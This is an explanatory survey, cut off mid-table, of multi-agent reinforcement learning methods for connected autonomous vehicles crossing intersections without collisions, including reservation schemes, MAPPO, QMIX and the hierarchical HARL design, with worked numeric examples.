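# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for collision avoidance among connected autonomous vehicles at intersections

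## The intersection as a problem for several learning vehicles

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several decision-making programs together, by trial and reward, in a shared environment. Researchers apply it to road intersections in the hope that connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) can cross without traffic lights or collisions. CAVs are self-driving vehicles that exchange data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. The radio link, called V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), carries messages between vehicles (V2V) and between vehicles and roadside units (V2I). In mixed traffic, CAVs share the road with human-driven vehicles, which the learned programs do not control and which do not transmit where they are going.

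Intersections make up a tiny part of the road network but account for a large share of its accidents. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) puts that share at between 25 and 45 percent of all vehicle collisions. A vehicle can approach an intersection without error and still end up in a collision it can no longer avoid, because the outcome depends on what the other vehicles do.

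### Conflict points and reservations

The North Carolina Department of Transportation defines a conflict point as a spot where two traffic streams cross, merge or diverge. A conventional four-way intersection has 32 of them, which the U.S. Department of Transportation breaks down into 16 crossing, 8 merging and 8 diverging. Work on CAVs mostly uses the term only for places where two routes cross or merge. If each vehicle keeps to a fixed route, safety inside the intersection depends on timing, because no two vehicles may occupy the same conflict point at once.

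The idea of reserving that time in advance goes back to *Multiagent Traffic Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2004). Their 2008 article describes the full scheme. A program in the vehicle sends a request to a roadside computer, called the intersection manager, with the vehicle's arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the vehicle's path across them. If the path crosses a tile when another vehicle has booked it, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it books the tiles and returns a confirmation, with limits on how the vehicle may accelerate while crossing. A rejected vehicle slows down and sends another request. No vehicle may enter without a confirmation, so a lost message delays a vehicle but cannot by itself cause a crash.

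The manager grants requests in the order they arrive, so the policy is called first-come-first-served. It needs very little information to run, which *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) also describes as an advantage.

Later designs often replace the tiles with conflict points. Their reservation table records which vehicle is expected at each conflict point in each future time step. In *HARL*, Li, Wu and He (2022) calculate that a vehicle of length *l*, at distance *d* from a conflict point and moving at speed *v*, occupies the point from *d*/*v* to (*d* + *l*)/*v*. For example, a vehicle 5 m long, 30 m away and moving at 10 m/s reaches the point after 3.0 s and clears it after 3.5 s.

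Two more vehicles of the same length and speed now approach on the crossing route, one 33 m from the point and the other 45 m. The nearer one occupies the point from 3.3 to 3.8 s, which overlaps with the first vehicle's interval, so the two conflict. The farther one occupies it from 4.5 to 5.0 s and does not conflict with the first vehicle. If the first vehicle drops at once to 7 m/s to let the nearer one through, its interval moves to 4.3 to 5.0 s, and it now conflicts with the farther one. Only a speed between about 7.8 and 7.9 m/s would let it cross between them. Otherwise, it must speed up to more than 10.6 m/s and go first, or slow to 6 m/s and go last.

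*D-HAL* (Li, Wu and He, 2023) adds a safety buffer to both ends of the interval to allow for the vehicles' widths and the angle at which the routes meet. With a buffer of 1 m on each side, the middle slot in the example disappears. In general, according to the paper, each potential encounter removes part of the range of good actions, leaving narrow, separate bands that shift whenever another vehicle changes speed. This causes much of the difficulty of learning to cross.

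A reservation in Dresner and Stone's scheme gives a vehicle permission to cross, whereas the table in D-HAL only forecasts which vehicles are on course to collide and is recalculated from their current speeds.

### Central managers and vehicles that decide for themselves

In central management, one computer sets the crossing order for all vehicles, as in Dresner and Stone's manager. In distributed management, the vehicles negotiate over V2V and each decides for itself, though a roadside unit may still collect and broadcast information.

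Distributed management does not require learning. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a version for small intersections that uses fixed rules and no roadside equipment. Each vehicle repeatedly broadcasts a claim that gives its lane, its turn and its arrival and exit times. When claims conflict, a stopped vehicle has priority over a moving one. If both vehicles are moving, the one with the earlier exit time has priority; if both are stopped, the one on the right does. A vehicle may enter once it has broadcast its claim for 0.4 s and no conflicting claim has priority. In a simulated intersection with one lane each way, this system handled about 0.7 vehicles per second, twice as many as a four-way stop. The scheme depends on all vehicles having the same set of claims, but the paper left tests of communication failure for future work.

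A central manager has information about the whole intersection and can find a better crossing order, but it needs computing power at every junction, accurate reports from every vehicle and synchronised clocks. Li, Wu and He warn in *HARL* that clock differences alone could lead to collisions. Vehicles that decide for themselves use the computers they already carry, but each has only a partial view, and their individually sensible decisions may produce a poor schedule.

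Learned systems tend to be distributed because a central policy would have to output one action per vehicle, and the number of vehicles keeps changing. With two possible actions each, ten vehicles have 1,024 joint actions. Most designs therefore give every vehicle a copy of one small policy (parameter sharing). Some designs are hybrids. *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (Gunarathna, Karunasekara and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which a central program assigns each vehicle an arrival time by a fixed algorithm, and a learned program in the vehicle adjusts its speed to meet it.

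Human-driven vehicles fit neither arrangement easily, since they cannot request or claim anything. Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for human drivers and assumed that every tile a vehicle with a green light might use was taken. CAVs facing a red light may cross only on the remaining tiles. This caution reduces capacity. In their simulations, the average delay fell steadily as the proportion of human drivers fell.

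### The decision process

Researchers usually write the learning problem down as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that several decision-makers act at once, "partially observable" that none of them sees everything, and "Markov" that the next situation depends only on the present one and on the actions taken in it. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, give a full version for a four-way intersection in mixed traffic:

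⟨ I, S, {Oᵢ}, {Aᵢ}, P, R, γ ⟩

I is the set of CAVs, and S is the set of possible states. A state lists every vehicle's position, speed, acceleration, distance to the stop line, waiting time, lane and intended movement, and whether it is a CAV. No vehicle has access to the full state. CAV *i* has a private observation from Oᵢ that contains its own current data and the last valid record it received about each of the other vehicles. Radio messages arrive late or get lost, so some of those records are stale, and two CAVs may hold different data about the same third vehicle.

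Aᵢ is the set of actions. In *SIGN-MAPPO* there are two, stop and go, and only the CAV at the head of its lane chooses between them; the vehicles behind it follow an ordinary car-following rule. Other designs let the policy set the speed. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026), each vehicle raises or lowers its target speed by 5 m/s once a second and cannot hold it steady. A stop/go policy leaves the details of motion to a conventional controller, while a speed policy can aim for a gap like the one in the example above if its steps are fine enough.

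The transition function P gives the probability of each next state. In Fan and colleagues' version, it depends on the actions the vehicles carry out, which may differ from the actions their policies output because there is a checking step between the two.

R is the reward, a number that the simulator returns after each step, and the designer chooses how heavily it penalizes a collision. Lifshits and colleagues use +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for every other step. These values still let a policy accept some risk of collision to save time, although the paper says they put safety strictly first. A vehicle loses 15 points by waiting three more seconds and 350 by crashing instead of crossing. If we count only that vehicle's own reward and ignore discounting, going now earns more than waiting whenever the risk of a collision is below about 4 percent.

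Richer rewards have the same property. Fan and colleagues add up seven terms for each vehicle, including one for yielding to a longer queue and one for a "go" that overlaps in time with a conflicting route, plus a shared term for how well the whole intersection drains. Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses only a weighted sum of traffic flow and collisions. (As printed, that formula has one minus sign too many and would pay a bonus for crashing, presumably a slip in the notation.)

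The last element, the discount factor γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step *t*. Li, Wu and He use a γ of 0.99 in *HARL*, with steps of 0.2 s. A collision five seconds ahead is therefore 25 steps away and keeps 78 percent of its weight. With a γ of 0.9 it would keep only 7 percent, and the policy would hardly learn to brake for it. Gunarathna and colleagues argue that no single value suits the task, because keeping a gap to the car in front is a short-term goal and reaching the intersection on schedule is a long-term one. Their learning method applies a different discount to each goal.

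Training produces a policy, a function from a vehicle's observation to its action. Here the policy is nearly always a neural network, and it often outputs a probability for each action. A value function estimates the total discounted reward to expect from a given situation onwards. Many of the systems combine the two in an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. Suppose the critic estimates 20 points for a vehicle nearing the stop line, the actor picks "go", and the vehicle ends up with 35. Because the result is 15 above the estimate, the training algorithm makes "go" more likely in similar situations and raises the critic's estimate. After a crash it does the reverse. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, explain that rewards from single runs vary a great deal and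 that measuring them against the critic's estimate steadies the learning.

### What learning offers over rules and optimisation

Besides first-come-first-served, most comparisons include longest-queue-first, which began as a way of running traffic lights and always lets the direction with the longest queue go. Both rules take little computation and are easy to predict, but both can waste space. As a signal policy, longest-queue-first holds back whole directions even when single vehicles could fit through a gap.

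Optimisation searches for the best schedule subject to explicit constraints, including that no two vehicles collide. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of vehicles grows. Li, Wu and He report in *D-HAL* that one standard technique, mixed-integer linear programming, can order only up to about 30 vehicles in real time. Gunarathna and colleagues point out that a slow answer is itself dangerous, because the vehicles move while the computer is working and the schedule may no longer be feasible. Hua and colleagues add that optimisation often needs a precise model of the system, which is not always available.

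Reinforcement learning moves the heavy computation to training, so a decision on the road takes one pass through a network. The policy can also learn ways of using gaps in traffic that nobody programmed.

Standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that vehicles avoid collisions. In *HARL*, Li, Wu and He tested a standard actor-critic method in simulated traffic that was 80 percent human-driven. Vehicles crossed in about 8 s on average under the learned policy, compared with 14 to 19 s under longest-queue-first signals. But the policy caused 185 collisions an hour in light traffic, 688 in medium and 996 in heavy, while the signals and the first-come-first-served rules caused none. In *D-HAL*, where every vehicle was a CAV, two standard learning methods got between 72 and 89 percent of vehicles through the intersection, while the rules got all of them through.

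Comparisons of speed need more care, because "first-come-first-served" names several different controllers. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, the rule added well under a second to the average trip. In *D-HAL*, Li and colleagues tested a rule of the same name, and vehicles took 47 s on average to travel little more than 100 m. The load was 5,400 vehicles an hour, which is within the range that Dresner and Stone tested. Dresner and Stone's system reserves individual tiles before a vehicle arrives, whereas the one in *D-HAL* ranks vehicles by their arrival at the crossing zone. A learned policy that outperforms the *D-HAL* rule might therefore not outperform Dresner and Stone's.

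### The simulators

Most of these experiments run in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator. SUMO represents each vehicle individually, with a length and a speed, as it moves along a lane. The lanes normally continue through the intersection, and SUMO's documentation describes vehicles driving on them much as they do on any other lane. SUMO suits studies with thousands of vehicles, but it leaves out most of what happens inside a car and does not simulate camera images or tyre slip.

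CARLA, the other usual choice, is a three-dimensional driving simulator. It models vehicle physics and produces simulated camera, lidar and radar data, so researchers can test perception and control together, but it requires much more computation per vehicle. Some studies use even simpler tools. Lifshits and colleagues chose HighwayEnv, which models only basic vehicle motion, to isolate coordination.

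The choice of simulator also affects what counts as a collision. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the program by default registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles on the same stretch of road falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 m. It checks for overlapping vehicles inside an intersection only if the user turns that option on. With the default settings, a study could therefore count cars that only drove close together as collisions and miss cars that drove through each other inside the intersection.

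## Training separate policies that must fit together

When only one vehicle is learning in these simulators, it can treat the other cars as part of the environment. They follow fixed rules, so an action that works early in training still works at the end. When the other cars are learning too, their behavior changes during training, and an action that worked early may later fail.

When two CAVs are on crossing routes, the rewards that Lifshits and colleagues use make going at once better than waiting three seconds if the risk of a collision is below about 4 percent. If the second vehicle goes at the same moment only 2 percent of the time, the first vehicle learns to go. But the second vehicle is also learning, and once it goes half the time, going is worth −125 points to the first vehicle, compared with 35 for waiting, even though the first vehicle observes nothing different.

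This problem is called non-stationarity. Wu, Chen and Zhu pointed out in *DCL-AIM* (2019) that it removes the usual guarantee that learning will settle on a good policy. It also makes stored experience outdated, because old recordings show the other vehicles behaving in ways they no longer do.

A shared reward also makes it hard to credit each vehicle for its own driving. If eight vehicles share one reward and two of them crash, the other six receive the same bad score even if they drove well. *COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes the opposite failure, in which a "lazy" vehicle contributes little but gets a good score because the others drove well. Rewarding each vehicle only for its own trip avoids both problems but tends to produce selfish driving.

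COIN rewards each vehicle for both its own trip and the group's performance. One critic estimates how well the vehicle's own trip will go, and another estimates the average reward of the whole group. To isolate one vehicle's contribution, the method subtracts a counterfactual baseline from the group estimate. This baseline uses every other vehicle's action but not that vehicle's own. If the group critic predicts 12 points and the baseline is 15, the vehicle's action lowered the group's predicted reward by 3 points, even if 12 is a good score.

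Zhang and colleagues tested COIN in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, at a four-way intersection with 30 vehicles, all self-driving. The collision rate was 3.94 percent with COIN, compared with 18.00 percent for vehicles that learned independently using PPO (explained below) and 21.82 percent for independent vehicles using the method that COIN extends. These seem to be shares of vehicle trips, since the rates for success, collision and leaving the road add up to about 97 percent. Better credit assignment thus prevented most of the collisions, but trips took about 9 percent longer than under the method COIN extends.

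The number of vehicles also changes, while an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs. Lifshits and colleagues give their central network five slots and fill the empty ones with zeros, so it can handle at most five vehicles. Other designs keep the number of controlled vehicles constant or use attention.

### One policy in every vehicle

Parameter sharing, in which all vehicles use one network, solves part of this problem. A vehicle that enters the area needs no training of its own, and the network learns from every vehicle's experience. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning to manage connected autonomous vehicles at tomorrow's intersections*, which introduced a system called adv.RAIM in 2022, was an early example of deep learning for the whole task. Its training used a curriculum through self-play, in which vehicles practise against copies of themselves on increasingly difficult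 tasks. The headline results, which measure time rather than collisions, were a 59 percent reduction in travel time compared with traffic lights and a 56 percent reduction in waiting time compared with other intersection managers.

Sharing one policy creates a problem of symmetry. Suppose two CAVs, each 5 m long, approach the same conflict point on crossing routes. Both are 30 m away and moving at 10 m/s, and each observes the other in mirror image, so their inputs are identical. Each will occupy the point from 3.0 to 3.5 s. A deterministic policy always gives the same output for the same input, so both vehicles take the same action:

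- If both speed up to 15 m/s, each occupies the point from 2.0 to 2.3 s.
- If both slow to 5 m/s, each occupies it from 6.0 to 7.0 s.
- If both stop, neither has a reason to start before the other.

After each action, the two vehicles' observations are again identical, so the tie never breaks. More training does not help, because no deterministic function of these inputs can send one vehicle ahead of the other.

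Exact ties are rare on a road, but near ties cause much the same problem. A vehicle that is 1 m closer arrives 0.1 s earlier, but it needs a 0.5 s lead to clear the point. The policy has to turn a tiny difference in its inputs into a large difference in behaviour, and an error in the measured distance could make both vehicles act as if they were ahead.

### Ways to break the tie

The simplest solution is a priority rule, such as letting the closer vehicle or the one on the right go first. The rule takes almost no computation, but both vehicles need the same information to apply it, and the order it gives may not be the best for traffic as a whole. Priority to the right also fails when four vehicles stop at once, since each has another on its right.

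A central schedule avoids the tie. Gunarathna and colleagues' coordinator treats each lane as a queue and assigns each vehicle an arrival time that leaves enough time for vehicles on conflicting lanes to clear. It recalculates the schedule when a new vehicle enters the area. This requires a working roadside computer and vehicles that arrive at their assigned times.

Adding each vehicle's number, its arm of the intersection or its position on a common map to the observation also makes the two inputs different. However, training may favour some numbers or arms for no good reason, and a list of numbers limits how many vehicles the group can include. Separate policies for turning left, going straight and turning right help only when the vehicles' routes differ in that way, so they don't break the tie between two vehicles going straight on crossing paths.

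Vehicles can agree on who goes first by exchanging messages, but they then depend on the radio. Symmetric vehicles running the same deterministic program will also send identical messages, so they still need some other difference to break the tie.

Finally, each vehicle can choose at random. If each picks "go" or "yield" with equal probability, they choose differently half the time, and from then on their observations differ. This needs no equipment or agreement. But a quarter of the time both yield and lose time. Another quarter of the time both go, and they must notice this and choose again while they can still brake.

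DCL-AIM handles such encounters by listing the vehicles' combined actions. It divides the road into cells and checks whether the cells a vehicle occupies or would enter next overlap with another vehicle's. A vehicle acts alone unless there is an overlap, in which case the vehicles involved choose from a joint table. The designers removed combinations that would cause a conflict, such as both vehicles continuing. The table splits the value of an encounter equally among the vehicles in it. When Wu and colleagues trained with individual rewards only, learning converged to a policy with longer delays.

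*COOR-PLT* (2022) objected that DCL-AIM could coordinate only two vehicles and that its form of learning did not suit complex traffic. Wu and colleagues wrote their update rules for groups of any size, but a joint table needs an entry for every combination of actions in every possible traffic situation, so it grows as fast as a central policy's set of choices when vehicles are added.

### Multi-agent PPO

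Most later systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm has access to every vehicle's position and action, but on the road each vehicle decides from its own observations. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the extra information is readily available.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, set out the multi-agent version, MAPPO. At an intersection it would work as follows:

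1. Every vehicle drives with a copy of the current policy, which gives a probability for each action *a* given the vehicle's observation *o*. The simulator records the observations, actions and rewards, along with the full state *s* of the traffic.
2. A critic with access to the full state estimates its value, V(s). For each step, the algorithm calculates the surprise δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is positive if things went better than expected. It adds up the present and later surprises, with less weight on the later ones, to get the advantage A of the action taken.
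3. The algorithm compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, using the ratio ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o). It adjusts the policy to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), usually with a small bonus for keeping some randomness.
4. It corrects the critic towards the rewards that actually followed, collects new data with the new policy and starts again.
5. When training ends, the critic is no longer needed. Each vehicle keeps only the policy.

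"Clip" means replacing any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy braked with a probability of 0.50 in a situation where braking had a positive advantage. Raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.60. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would improve the objective only down to 0.40. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not strictly prevent them.

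In a group, this caution also slows the change in the other agents' environments. Yu, Velu and colleagues suggest that this is why multi-agent training works better with small updates. They recommend an ε below 0.2 and, on hard tasks, no more than ten passes over the same data. Their explanation is a hypothesis, though it fits their experiments, in which a very small ε slowed learning but gave steadier results.

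The central critic seems to matter more as the group grows. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, two-player policies scored about the same with the critic as without it (23.89 and 24.00 points out of 25). With five players, the averages were 23.04 with the critic and 20.75 without it. The critic's input must also be well chosen. In StarCraft battles with many units, joining all the units' observations into one long input worked badly. None of the tests involved driving, and all used a small set of actions, so the results support MAPPO as a training method but do not show that it makes traffic safe.

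Centralized training has drawbacks if it moves out of the simulator. Hua and colleagues list the expense of a central controller, the private data that vehicles would have to share, and the possibility of one failure stopping the whole process. A central critic can teach the policy to use a difference between two vehicles' observations, but it cannot break a tie on the road when those observations are the same.

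### Value decomposition

Value decomposition trains a value for the whole group and divides it among the vehicles. Each vehicle's network estimates Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ), the value of taking action aᵢ given its observation. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds these up:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N

The algorithm compares the sum of the vehicles' estimated values with the group's reward plus the best value estimated for the next situation. It then passes the difference back through the sum to adjust every vehicle's network. If a vehicle's action regularly coincides with good group results, its network learns to assign that action a higher value.

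QMIX replaces the sum with a small "mixing" network that has access to the full state. Its weights must not be negative, so that ∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every vehicle, which means the group's value cannot fall if one vehicle's value rises. Each vehicle can then choose its own best action, and together these choices maximise Q_total. The vehicles no longer need the mixing network after training.

This restriction fits crossing traffic poorly. A vehicle does better to go if the other waits, and to wait if the other goes. But if QMIX ranks "go" above "wait" for one vehicle, the group value can't be lower when that vehicle goes than when it waits, whatever the other vehicle does. QMIX can still find the right pair of actions if the observations distinguish the vehicles, but it cannot represent the values of all four combinations correctly. Hua and colleagues describe later variants that relax the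 restriction.

In *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a modified QMIX in SUMO. The intersection had four arms with two incoming lanes each, and the policy controlled eight CAVs, one per lane. Every tenth of a second, each CAV chose one of seven accelerations based on its own position, speed and identity number. A standard car-following model controlled the simulated human-driven vehicles, setting each one's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The CAVs did not observe these vehicles.

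At 150 vehicles per hour per lane, the best saved QMIX policy had no collisions in its test episode and averaged 13.5 m/s. A single-agent version of PPO had four collisions and averaged 10.5 m/s. When Guo and colleagues doubled the traffic and retrained the QMIX policy, it also had four collisions.

The lighter traffic was 150 vehicles an hour in each lane, or one every 24 s, and an episode lasted only 20 s. The paper notes that at times only CAVs were on the road. The program also slowed any CAV that came too close to another vehicle, so learning was not the only reason there were no collisions. The comparison still suggests that training for the group helped, but it is not a test of QMIX against MAPPO.

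### Attention and learned messages

Attention lets a network take in a varying number of vehicles and give more weight to the more relevant ones. The network scores each neighbour, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the neighbours' data. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A fourth neighbour would change the weights but not the number of values in the result. COIN uses attention only in the critic, to judge how vehicles affect one another during training. An actor can also use attention on the road if it has data about the neighbours.

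*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention in both. A roadside unit with lidar monitors the intersection, runs separate policies for vehicles turning left, going straight and turning right, and sends steering, throttle and brake commands to the CAVs. "Decentralised execution" is a loose description of this system because every decision comes from the roadside unit.

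Training had two stages. The policies first learned offline from recordings of real traffic at German intersections. The algorithm rewarded them for staying close to the recorded driving and used conservative estimates of the value of actions that the recordings did not contain. MAPPO then refined the policies in CARLA. Policies that had gone through the first stage reached a high success rate much sooner than policies trained from scratch.

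The tests used five vehicles and up to three pedestrians. The system controlled one, two or three of the vehicles, and CARLA's traffic program drove the rest. In 10,000 episodes for each group size, the system failed once with one CAV (0.01 percent), three times with two (0.03 percent) and twice with three (0.02 percent). These are too few failures to say that one group size is safer than another. The three-CAV policy also failed in 0.02 percent of episodes on a map of a real intersection in Tokyo. The paper gives no separate count of collisions.

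Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed in 5.31 percent of episodes when it controlled one vehicle in the same scenario. The learned policy had trained at that intersection and had an overhead view from the roadside unit, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of learning. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of attention, because the only comparison between versions of the system concerns the offline stage.

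A vehicle can receive a message that already combines the data about its neighbours, instead of processing each neighbour's data itself. In the 2026 system by Lifshits and colleagues, a central "master" network takes in the positions and velocities of all the vehicles and broadcasts four numbers between −1 and 1, which have no preprogrammed meaning. Each vehicle has a "worker" network that combines these numbers with the vehicle's own position and velocity and has no other information about the traffic. All workers receive the same numbers, but one can learn to speed up and another to slow down because their vehicles' positions differ.

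The training method limits non-stationarity by alternating which policies learn. After an initial phase of joint training, the master stays fixed while the workers learn, and then the workers stay fixed while the master learns. The master's reward is the lowest reward among the workers. When the average was used instead, the success rate in testing fell to 80 percent, presumably because several quick crossings can offset one bad result in an average.

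The tests covered 72 intersection scenarios in HighwayEnv. Of the five vehicles in each, three were learning and two drove straight at 20 m/s regardless of the other vehicles. In 100 test episodes the system had no collisions, while two other learning methods had 35 and 31. Its vehicles also crossed faster, in 7.8 steps on average compared with 12.7 and 13.2. When all five vehicles used the learned policy, without further training, 94 of 100 episodes succeeded and six ended in collisions. The test scenarios came from the same 72 used in training, and all methods ran with a single random seed.

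Lifshits and colleagues also replaced the broadcast message with random numbers or zeros. The average reward fell from 56.6 with the real message to 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with zeros, so the workers clearly depend on the broadcast. Part of the much larger drop with zeros may have occurred because the workers had rarely seen that input in training. A worker that loses the broadcast loses all its information about other traffic, and policies that pass data along a graph of neighbouring vehicles face a similar risk when packets go missing.

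### What a collision penalty can and cannot do

Every design trained on a collision penalty is limited by the fact that the penalty discourages crashes but does not rule them out. To see how much a penalty can achieve, suppose the two tied vehicles have both stopped at the line, and every second each one independently goes with probability *p*. If only one goes, it gets 50 points and the other gets 35. If both go, they crash and lose 300 points each. If both wait, each loses 5 points and they try again.

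Without discounting, the expected reward is highest when each vehicle has about an 11 percent chance of going each second. About 6 percent of ties then end in a crash, and the average wait is roughly 4 s. If the penalty is ten times higher, the best probability drops to 4 percent and only 2 percent of ties end in a crash, but the average wait rises to 12 s. The crash risk is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the penalty, and it reaches zero only if the vehicles never go.

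Breaking the tie removes this risk but not the trade-off between time and safety. The trained policy also only approximates the best one and may do worse in situations that were rare in training. This is one reason a standard actor-critic method can cause hundreds of simulated collisions an hour despite a penalty for collisions.

Designers cannot raise the collision penalty without limit, because rare, enormous losses make the rewards vary more and the learning less stable. Some systems therefore cap the losses. Guo and colleagues subtract 5 points for each vehicle in a collision but never let the group's score for a step fall below −5. Eight vehicles at full speed earn 8 points per step, so even a pile-up can lower the score by at most 13 points in the step when it happens. The group earns more than that in two steps (0.2 s) of free driving.

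DCL-AIM removes an action from the available choices when both vehicles are trying to enter the same cells, so no reward can lead a vehicle to choose it. *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) also replaced large collision penalties with a separate safety mechanism, and reported that the policy learned faster as a result. Training could then focus on crossing quickly, but the policy was suitable only for vehicles with the same mechanism.

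## Upper and lower policies that push a vehicle forward and hold it back

A vehicle can resolve a conflict at an intersection by speeding up or by waiting, but a single shared policy tends to choose the same option for both vehicles. In *HARL* (hierarchical adversarial reinforcement learning), Li and colleagues instead give every CAV two policies. The upper policy can only increase speed, the lower policy mostly reduces it, and the vehicle normally executes the sum of their actions.

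The split follows from how HARL uses its reservation table. At every step, a program takes the vehicles in order of their distance from the last conflict point on their routes, closest first, and assigns each one the time slots it is on course to use. If a vehicle requests a slot that overlaps with one another vehicle already holds, the conflict can end if the holder clears the point sooner or the requester arrives later.

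In the earlier example, two vehicles are moving at 10 m/s, 30 m and 33 m from a conflict point. The nearer one holds the slot from 3.0 to 3.5 s, and the farther one requests 3.3 to 3.8 s. If the nearer vehicle speeds up by 0.5 m/s now and by another 0.5 m/s half a second later, it clears the point at 3.2 s, just before the other arrives. If it keeps its speed, the farther vehicle has to slow to about 9.4 m/s.

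HARL trains the upper policy to protect the vehicle's own slot and the lower policy to keep the vehicle out of other vehicles' slots. In busy traffic, a vehicle is often the holder with one neighbour and the requester with another, so both policies run all the time.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The upper policy acts every 2 s and can increase the vehicle's speed by 0 to 2 m/s. The lower policy acts every 0.5 s and can change the speed by −0.55 to +0.4 m/s. Each CAV has one pair of these policies for the approach and another pair, with the same limits, for inside the intersection.

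On the approach, both policies observe the vehicle's position on a common map, its speed, heading and route, and data about up to nine vehicles on each route through the intersection. Six numbers describe each of those vehicles: two coordinates, speed, heading, whether it is turning left, and whether it conflicts with the observing vehicle. If each of the eight incoming lanes allows two movements, there are 16 routes and 864 of these numbers. This fixed layout lets an ordinary network handle a changing number of vehicles, but it leaves out any beyond the ninth on a route.

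Inside the intersection, the policies use three square grids centred on the observing vehicle. One shows vehicles going straight, another those turning left, and the third those in conflict with it. Each cell contains its occupant's speed, or zero if empty. In both pairs, the lower policy also receives the upper policy's latest action, so it can learn how much speed it has to offset.

The map position and route also let the shared policies break the tie between two CAVs in mirror-image positions.

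The table and the observations also cover human-driven vehicles, which requires knowing which way each one will turn. Li and colleagues do not explain how a CAV would find this out about a car that transmits nothing, though in a simulation the program can look up the route.

Only the upper policy is rewarded for saving time. It loses 1 point for every step its vehicle spends in the intersection area and gains 50 when the vehicle leaves. It also loses 300 if another vehicle requests a slot that its own vehicle holds. These points add up over the 2 s between its actions. The lower policy loses 50 if its vehicle is on course to enter a slot that another vehicle holds, and otherwise gets zero.

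As printed, neither reward has a separate term for a physical collision. The policies learn to avoid overlaps in the forecast, which prevents collisions only if the forecast is accurate. The forecast assumes that every vehicle will keep its current speed, so it is least reliable when a vehicle is about to brake or accelerate.

All the policies learn by soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration. Unlike PPO, SAC reuses past experience, here up to 500,000 stored records for each policy. This makes good use of the simulator's data, although non-stationarity makes older records less reliable.

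### Adding the two actions

The vehicle's proposed change of speed for each short step is

a = a_upper / N + a_lower

where N is the number of lower-policy steps in one upper-policy step. With steps of 2 s and 0.5 s, N is 4. If the upper policy chooses to add 1.2 m/s and the lower policy chooses −0.45 m/s, the result is 1.2/4 − 0.45 = −0.15 m/s. The vehicle slows slightly.

The upper policy's contribution then stays at 0.3 m/s per step for 2 s while the lower policy makes three more choices. If these are −0.45, 0 and +0.2 m/s, the speed changes by −0.15, +0.3 and +0.5 m/s. The vehicle slows for a second, then accelerates, and ends up 0.5 m/s faster than it started. The upper policy can therefore decide about progress less often, while the lower policy makes quick corrections.

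With these ranges, the lower policy can only slightly outweigh the upper one. Every half-second, the upper policy can add up to 0.5 m/s and the lower policy can subtract up to 0.55 m/s. Even when the upper policy adds nothing, the vehicle brakes at no more than 1.1 m/s² and needs about 100 m to stop from its maximum speed of 15 m/s. The simulated vehicles could brake at 5 m/s², which would stop them in 22.5 m. If the ranges are correct, the policies could not use most of the available braking.

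The timing is uncertain, however. Li and colleagues give the lower policy's action length as 0.5 s when describing the policies, but list a "unit action step" of 0.2 s in their settings. The 0.2 s step cannot simply be a subdivision of the 0.5 s action, because 0.5 is not a multiple of 0.2.

If the lower policy acts every 0.2 s, N is 10 and the example gives 1.2/10 − 0.45 = −0.33 m/s. The vehicle could then brake at 2.75 m/s² and stop from 15 m/s in about 41 m. The successor system, D-HAL, uses 0.2 s, which supports this reading, as does the paper's acceleration cap of 2.5 m/s², which would never take effect with 0.5 s steps. However, the near balance between 0.5 and 0.55 m/s looks deliberate and exists only when N is 4. The correct step length is unclear from the text, so anyone trying to reproduce HARL would have to test both versions.

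The discrepancy matters less for the discount factor of 0.99. With 0.5 s steps, a penalty 5 s ahead would keep 90 percent of its weight instead of 78 percent, so a policy can learn from it in either version.

### Collisions and crossing times in mixed traffic

Li and colleagues tested HARL in SUMO at a four-way intersection without traffic lights, with two incoming lanes on each arm. Human-driven vehicles made up 80 percent of the traffic and were simulated with a standard car-following model. The baselines included longest-queue-first signals and SAC without the two levels. Crossing time was measured from 30 m before the stop line until the vehicle left the intersection.

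| Vehicles per lane per hour | Collisions per hour, HARL | Collisions per hour, SAC alone | Crossing time, HARL | Crossing time, SAC alone | Crossing time, signals |
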